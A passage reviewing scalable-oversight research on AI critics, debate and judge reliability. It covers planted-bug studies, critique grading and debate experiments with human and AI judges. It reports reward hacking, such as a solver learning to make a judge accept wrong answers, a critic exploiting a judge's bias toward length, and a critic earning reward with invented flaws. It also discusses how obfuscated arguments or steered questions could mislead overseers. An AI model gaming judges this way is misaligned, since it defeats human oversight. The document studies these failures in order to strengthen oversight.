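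Letting a model reason longer on each attempt can improve its judgment of steps more than giving it more attempts. When Pandit and colleagues let the model gpt-oss-20b reason for longer, its score for judging individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts made almost no difference.

### People and AI looking for planted bugs

OpenAI trained an early critic model, CriticGPT, to help people review computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate lists, but the altered version returned several references to the same list, so changing one changed them all. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code they had altered, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT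 to write critiques that they would rank highly.

Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code with planted bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons: people wrote fewer comments, some didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers think it is surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

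The contractors who planted bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, so the comparison wasn't designed to favour the models. However, OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. When contractors started from its comments, each attached to a quoted piece of code, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, other contractors preferred these joint critiques to critiques by unaided people more than 60% of the time.

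AI help seems to direct people to real bugs, but the evidence is indirect because the ratings are of finished critiques, not of where reviewers looked. The contractors mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, much as a judge in a debate checks a place that somebody else has pointed out. This suggests that reviewers will often miss the bugs that the AI misses.

In mathematics, even experts struggle to agree on where a solution goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level training and gave them reference solutions, because the annotators hesitated whenever they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. For the hardest group of problems, the first three annotators still agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions that made it into the test, compared with 80% of the correct ones. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all the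 solutions collected because no three out of five annotators gave the same answer.

### Grading the critique

Rewarding a critic only for the right verdict does little to teach it to find the real error. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in a model trained to read a proof, list its problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0, the model could earn the full reward by also giving 0, even if it had invented every problem on its list.

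Shao and colleagues had experts grade the critiques written by their critic model, and trained a second model to do the same by checking whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's grade, so an accurate score supported by invented problems gets no reward.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model graded the critiques here too, so part of the gain could come from the critic learning to write critiques that model rates highly. Kong and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained one critic on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and explanations, and compared only their verdicts. The critic trained on verdicts alone rejected 67% of flawed proofs and the other rejected 72%, though the test had just 94 proofs.

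The final system, with more training data and eight passes over each proof, rejected 85% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79% of the valid ones. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 80% of the flawed ones and accepted 63% of the valid ones. These figures don't show how often either system identified the right error.

Shao and colleagues used their critic to train a model that writes proofs. They had found that such a model tends to call its own proof correct even when a separate critic easily finds flaws. So they made it assess its own work, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

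Li and colleagues call this training debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Its main advantage is that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human annotators entirely by running the critic many times on each proof and keeping an objection only if most checks confirmed it.

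Adding a rival model does not replace this kind of checking. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that two models debating competitively caught far fewer errors than the stronger model did alone.

### Testing critics on obfuscated arguments

Most of these arguments are short. The average solution has five to nine steps in ProcessBench and about nine in Hard2Verify. Each split in the running example also has nine subclaims. Suppose an opponent could pick the false subclaim out of nine 70% of the time. Over four splits, it would reach the false leaf in 24% of debates (0.7^4), compared with 1 in 6,561 if it chose at random. If the debates were independent, eleven of them would have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw.

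A prover who obfuscates the argument tries to lower that 70% to one in nine. The benchmarks can't show how often this would succeed, because nobody designed their arguments to make errors hard to find. They also contain only errors that somebody has already found. Zheng and colleagues dropped the solutions their experts couldn't agree on, and Barkallah and colleagues used errors that authors had disclosed or referees had reported. An error that no expert can find would appear in these datasets as a correct step, if it appeared at all.

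A direct test could work like this:

1. An author, human or AI, argues for a conclusion that the experimenters know to be false, and earns a reward if equally capable critics can't find the flaw. The author can use Barnes and Christiano's recipe, and so may not know where the flaw is either.
2. The experimenters locate the flaw by having people check every step, or by using a secret such as the factors of a number.
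3. The critics look for the flaw with far too little time to check everything. The experimenters tell some of them that the conclusion is false.
4. The critics also receive sound arguments of the same length on the same subjects, so that the experimenters can count invented errors.
5. The experimenters repeat the test with longer arguments. If doubling the number of steps halves the critics' success, they are probably doing little better than guessing.

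The critics would almost certainly fail if they had to factor large numbers, so the test would be more informative in subjects such as physics, statistics or programming. It would take a lot of time but would not be impossible. Checking every leaf of the running example once would take 109 hours, and annotating Hard2Verify took more than four times as long.

None of these experiments included such a test. McAleese and colleagues came closest, because their contractors tried to plant bugs that an AI critic would miss, but the contractors knew where every bug was. The physics debates didn't include a systematic test of this kind either.

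## What judges choose to question in debates

An opponent who finds the flawed step still has to get the judge to look at it, and the judge has to recognise the error. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments on both problems, using people and AI models as judges. In some, the judge asks questions and decides when to stop, while in others the debaters choose everything the judge sees.

### Judging one step without seeing the others

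The research organisation Ought (2020) avoided choosing a step by having people judge all of them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all of its steps passed.

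Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and about four steps per claim, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the passing mark for a step after seeing the results, and with another reasonable mark the procedure was right 59% of the time.

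Different judges often gave the same step very different probabilities, which matters more as arguments get longer. Judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims. If their mistakes on different steps were independent, they passed a sound step about 80% of the time and would pass a sound ten-step argument about one time in nine. Ought traced many of the wrong rejections to the experts who built the trees, so the judges were probably somewhat more accurate than this.

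Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under a more lenient standard. In eight, the judges hadn't noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotes from the review, and no quote shows that something is absent, so an honest expert could know exactly what was wrong and be unable to show it.

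### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the judge much more control. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and debaters. Each debate was about a hard question with two possible answers, based on a science fiction story of around 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the story, while the judge could see only what they quoted from it.

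In each round, the judge could ask questions, explain a doubt, or tell one side what it had to prove. The judge also gave each answer a probability that the debaters could see. Each debater then replied in up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotes. The judge decided when to stop.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half of the time. Judges started with almost no idea which answer was right. They chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the model often repeated quotes it had already used.

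Michael and colleagues then went through the human sessions that judges got wrong, including about 25 debates. Many had more than one cause:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
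| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest side didn't respond to the other | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest expert | – | 52% |

The last row explains much of the difference between the two formats. A judge who questions one dishonest expert has to guess what that expert is leaving out. Some judges managed this with careful questions, but an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

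Judges who stopped after one round had read only the opening statements, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's, so neither debater had been able to rebut the other. Judges who stopped right after changing sides gave the debaters no chance to respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both cases.

The scoring rule gave judges little reason to end a debate early. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. In the human debates, a round improved the first part of the score by 0.09 on average, nearly twice the penalty. If one more round were certain to settle the question, any judge less than about 99% sure should ask for it. But judges were often overconfident. Among those who ended a human debate at least 95% confident, 88% were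 right.

In other debates, the judge focused on the wrong point. Some judges misread the question, and 8% of the debates judged incorrectly depended on slight differences in meaning. Asking more questions would help such a judge only if a debater noticed the misunderstanding and corrected it.

### Whether asking questions helps

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read a text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker and less consistent benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan's team also tested judges who could ask questions and saw no significant benefit. Kenton's team let judges ask questions between rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judge questions with a Qwen model, found no significant effect on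 accuracy, and left them out of their main experiments.

The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so their main choice was whether to check what the debaters said. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve working out a rule from coloured grids. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

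Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself:

| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
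| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. For instance, if a critic named an input on which the program fails, the judge would work through it. In the last two pairs, the judges mostly summarised the disagreement. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain by listening to them. With only five pairs, we can't separate these two explanations. A simpler prompt also cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

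Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A judge with little time could therefore read one objection, check it, and stop. This may not apply to training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When they weakened the judge further, an extra round in which the solver answered the critic could make up for it.

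Without a critic, the solver learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training went on. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues note that the limit also keeps a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. An opponent who has to explain why a 30-step argument fails would have the same problem.

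### Spending a limited number of checks

A judge can also use signals other than the debaters' arguments to decide what to check. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tests a judge who can verify only 10% to 30% of a model's answers. Without any checks, 75.8% of the answers were correct. Choosing which answers to verify by their length, on the theory that invented answers are wordier, raised accuracy to between 79.2% and 87.6%, depending on the share verified. Choosing them by how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote raised accuracy to between 81.7% and 90.2%.

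If checking a wrong answer always corrected it, random checks would reach about 78% with the smallest budget and 83% with the largest. Length is therefore barely better than chance with the smallest budget, while the model's own uncertainty is clearly better. A prover could defeat the length signal by learning to write shorter answers. The uncertainty signal would also fail if the model were confidently wrong, and it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which the reader of a finished argument doesn't have.

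Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who has time to ask one AI system a limited number of questions. The person may ask anything, but only certain answers count as evidence. Suppose the system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Its explanation of the schedule may help the organiser decide where to look, but proves nothing. Checking a randomly chosen requirement against the room bookings does provide evidence, because a schedule with conflicts has a known chance of failing that check whatever the system says.

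An AI system can influence what people ask next. For example, its answer may draw the organiser's attention to the morning sessions when the conflict is in the afternoon. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser can still let earlier answers guide the questions, as long as each round also includes a check whose chance of catching an error the system can't change, such as a uniformly random one. Their guarantee also allows for people who make mistakes while checking, but only if the error rate is known.

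The researchers haven't tested the method with people. In simulations, one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The questioner did reject most of the wrong answers the researchers had told the other model to defend.

A model can also use tools to check a claim. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that turns a claim into a list of things to verify and gathers evidence for each. Another model took about ten times as long to do its work when it used the system. The evaluation used only 12 problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. The system also still relies on a language model to write the list. If the list leaves out the important condition, even perfect tools will check the wrong things, much as Ought's judges approved arguments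 with missing evidence.

### Style, speaking order and prior beliefs

Most judges in recent experiments with people could not ask the debaters questions, so the debaters decided what to discuss. Several studies tested whether debaters could also influence the verdict by how they discussed it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, without inventing evidence. They made the arguments longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or anchored them to information from early in the debate. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

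These changes made people 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. Each kind of change had a similar effect, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. The experiment also had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped overall.

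People who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons, such as motive or opportunity. This might mean that judges should ask about physical evidence first. It might also mean that careful readers notice such evidence and would have done well anyway.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder.

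In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that when debaters took turns, an AI judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always had the last word. The debates covered moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no correct answers, so the study could not measure the judge's accuracy. The judge could ask questions only when it faced a single expert.

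Carro and her colleagues first asked each model for its own view, and later had it defend both sides. Models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but another model rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who goes by the quality of the writing could therefore favour the debater arguing against its own view. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, based on a description of the judge.

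In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, where people could ask questions but heard only one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group gained about 16 points but finished only about nine points ahead because it started lower.

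Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate first did not help. Results for AI judges without assigned beliefs were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

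### The right step, judged wrongly

An opponent can lead the judge to the decisive step and still lose if the judge gets that step wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) measures such errors in 14 AI judges that read text and images. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with an ordinary, plausible explanation than when they came with none. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted that answer more than a third of the time after seeing a plausible one, but only 10% of the time after seeing an empty explanation in the same format.

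Training could make such mistakes more common at the leaf steps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI output to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. A judge who normally errs on one leaf step in a thousand might therefore err much more often on the leaf steps that trained debaters choose.

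In May 2025, Irving proposed a way for debate to tolerate systematic errors in human answers in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob, the opponent, chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any other.

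If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any share ε of the answers. Suppose ε is 1% and the only questions are the 6,561 leaves of the running example, so Bob can mark 65 of them. If all leaves must be true, he needs to mark only one to defeat an honest Alice. In the majority tree, he would need to mark at least 625, so Alice wins. If ε were 10%, Bob could mark 656 leaves, which is enough to defeat her in the majority tree too.

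But it isn't clear which set of questions the 1% refers to. If it refers to the questions people normally answer, and there are a million of them, Bob can mark 10,000, enough to cover every leaf in the tree. A commenter on the post similarly pointed out that the answers relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, in which case Bob could reject all of them and Alice could never win.

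The percentage could instead refer to the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Researchers can collect these from the debates, but people may answer them wrongly far more than 1% of the time. Irving notes that debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely face otherwise, so a low error rate on ordinary questions wouldn't guarantee safety.

Bob's rule would also be far too long to write out, so, as in cross-examination, Irving would save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask Cliff about each question as it comes up, resetting him every time. The judge tests Cliff on sample questions to confirm he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to know in advance how to recognise every kind of question that people get wrong.

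Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare against. One reply was that a team of experts with more time could re-examine a sample. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second method would show how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much error people make.

### Asking for reliability instead of a small improvement

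None of these experiments deliberately tested arguments whose flaw the honest side could not find. The 2020 physics debates are still the main source of such cases. Ought's experts and the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study had the whole text, and Liu and colleagues gave both sides the same facts. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their debates.

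In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes called for experiments with well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She wanted researchers to test whether debate produces the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Researchers need many debates to detect a small improvement, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. Irving agreed, and said that this high standard had set the physics debates apart from some later experiments. Pfau was more interested in how much debate training AI systems would need to become reliable on questions whose answers are harder to check. He expected them to carry over useful skills from questions with checkable answers.

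The 2026 experiments with people illustrate Barnes's point. Carro and colleagues had hundreds of participants each judge one debate of about 600 words. Debate improved their accuracy significantly, but they were still wrong 42% of the time. Michael and colleagues had only 19 participants, who practised for months and could question the debaters. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged.

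Testing judges against a high standard doesn't necessarily require a large experiment. If judges are right in all 59 of 59 independent debates, researchers can be 95% confident that their true accuracy is above 95%. The two best judges' 36 correct verdicts would similarly imply an accuracy of at least 92%, except that Michael and colleagues identified those judges only after seeing the results. To learn about obfuscated arguments, researchers would have to include enough of them in the 59 debates.
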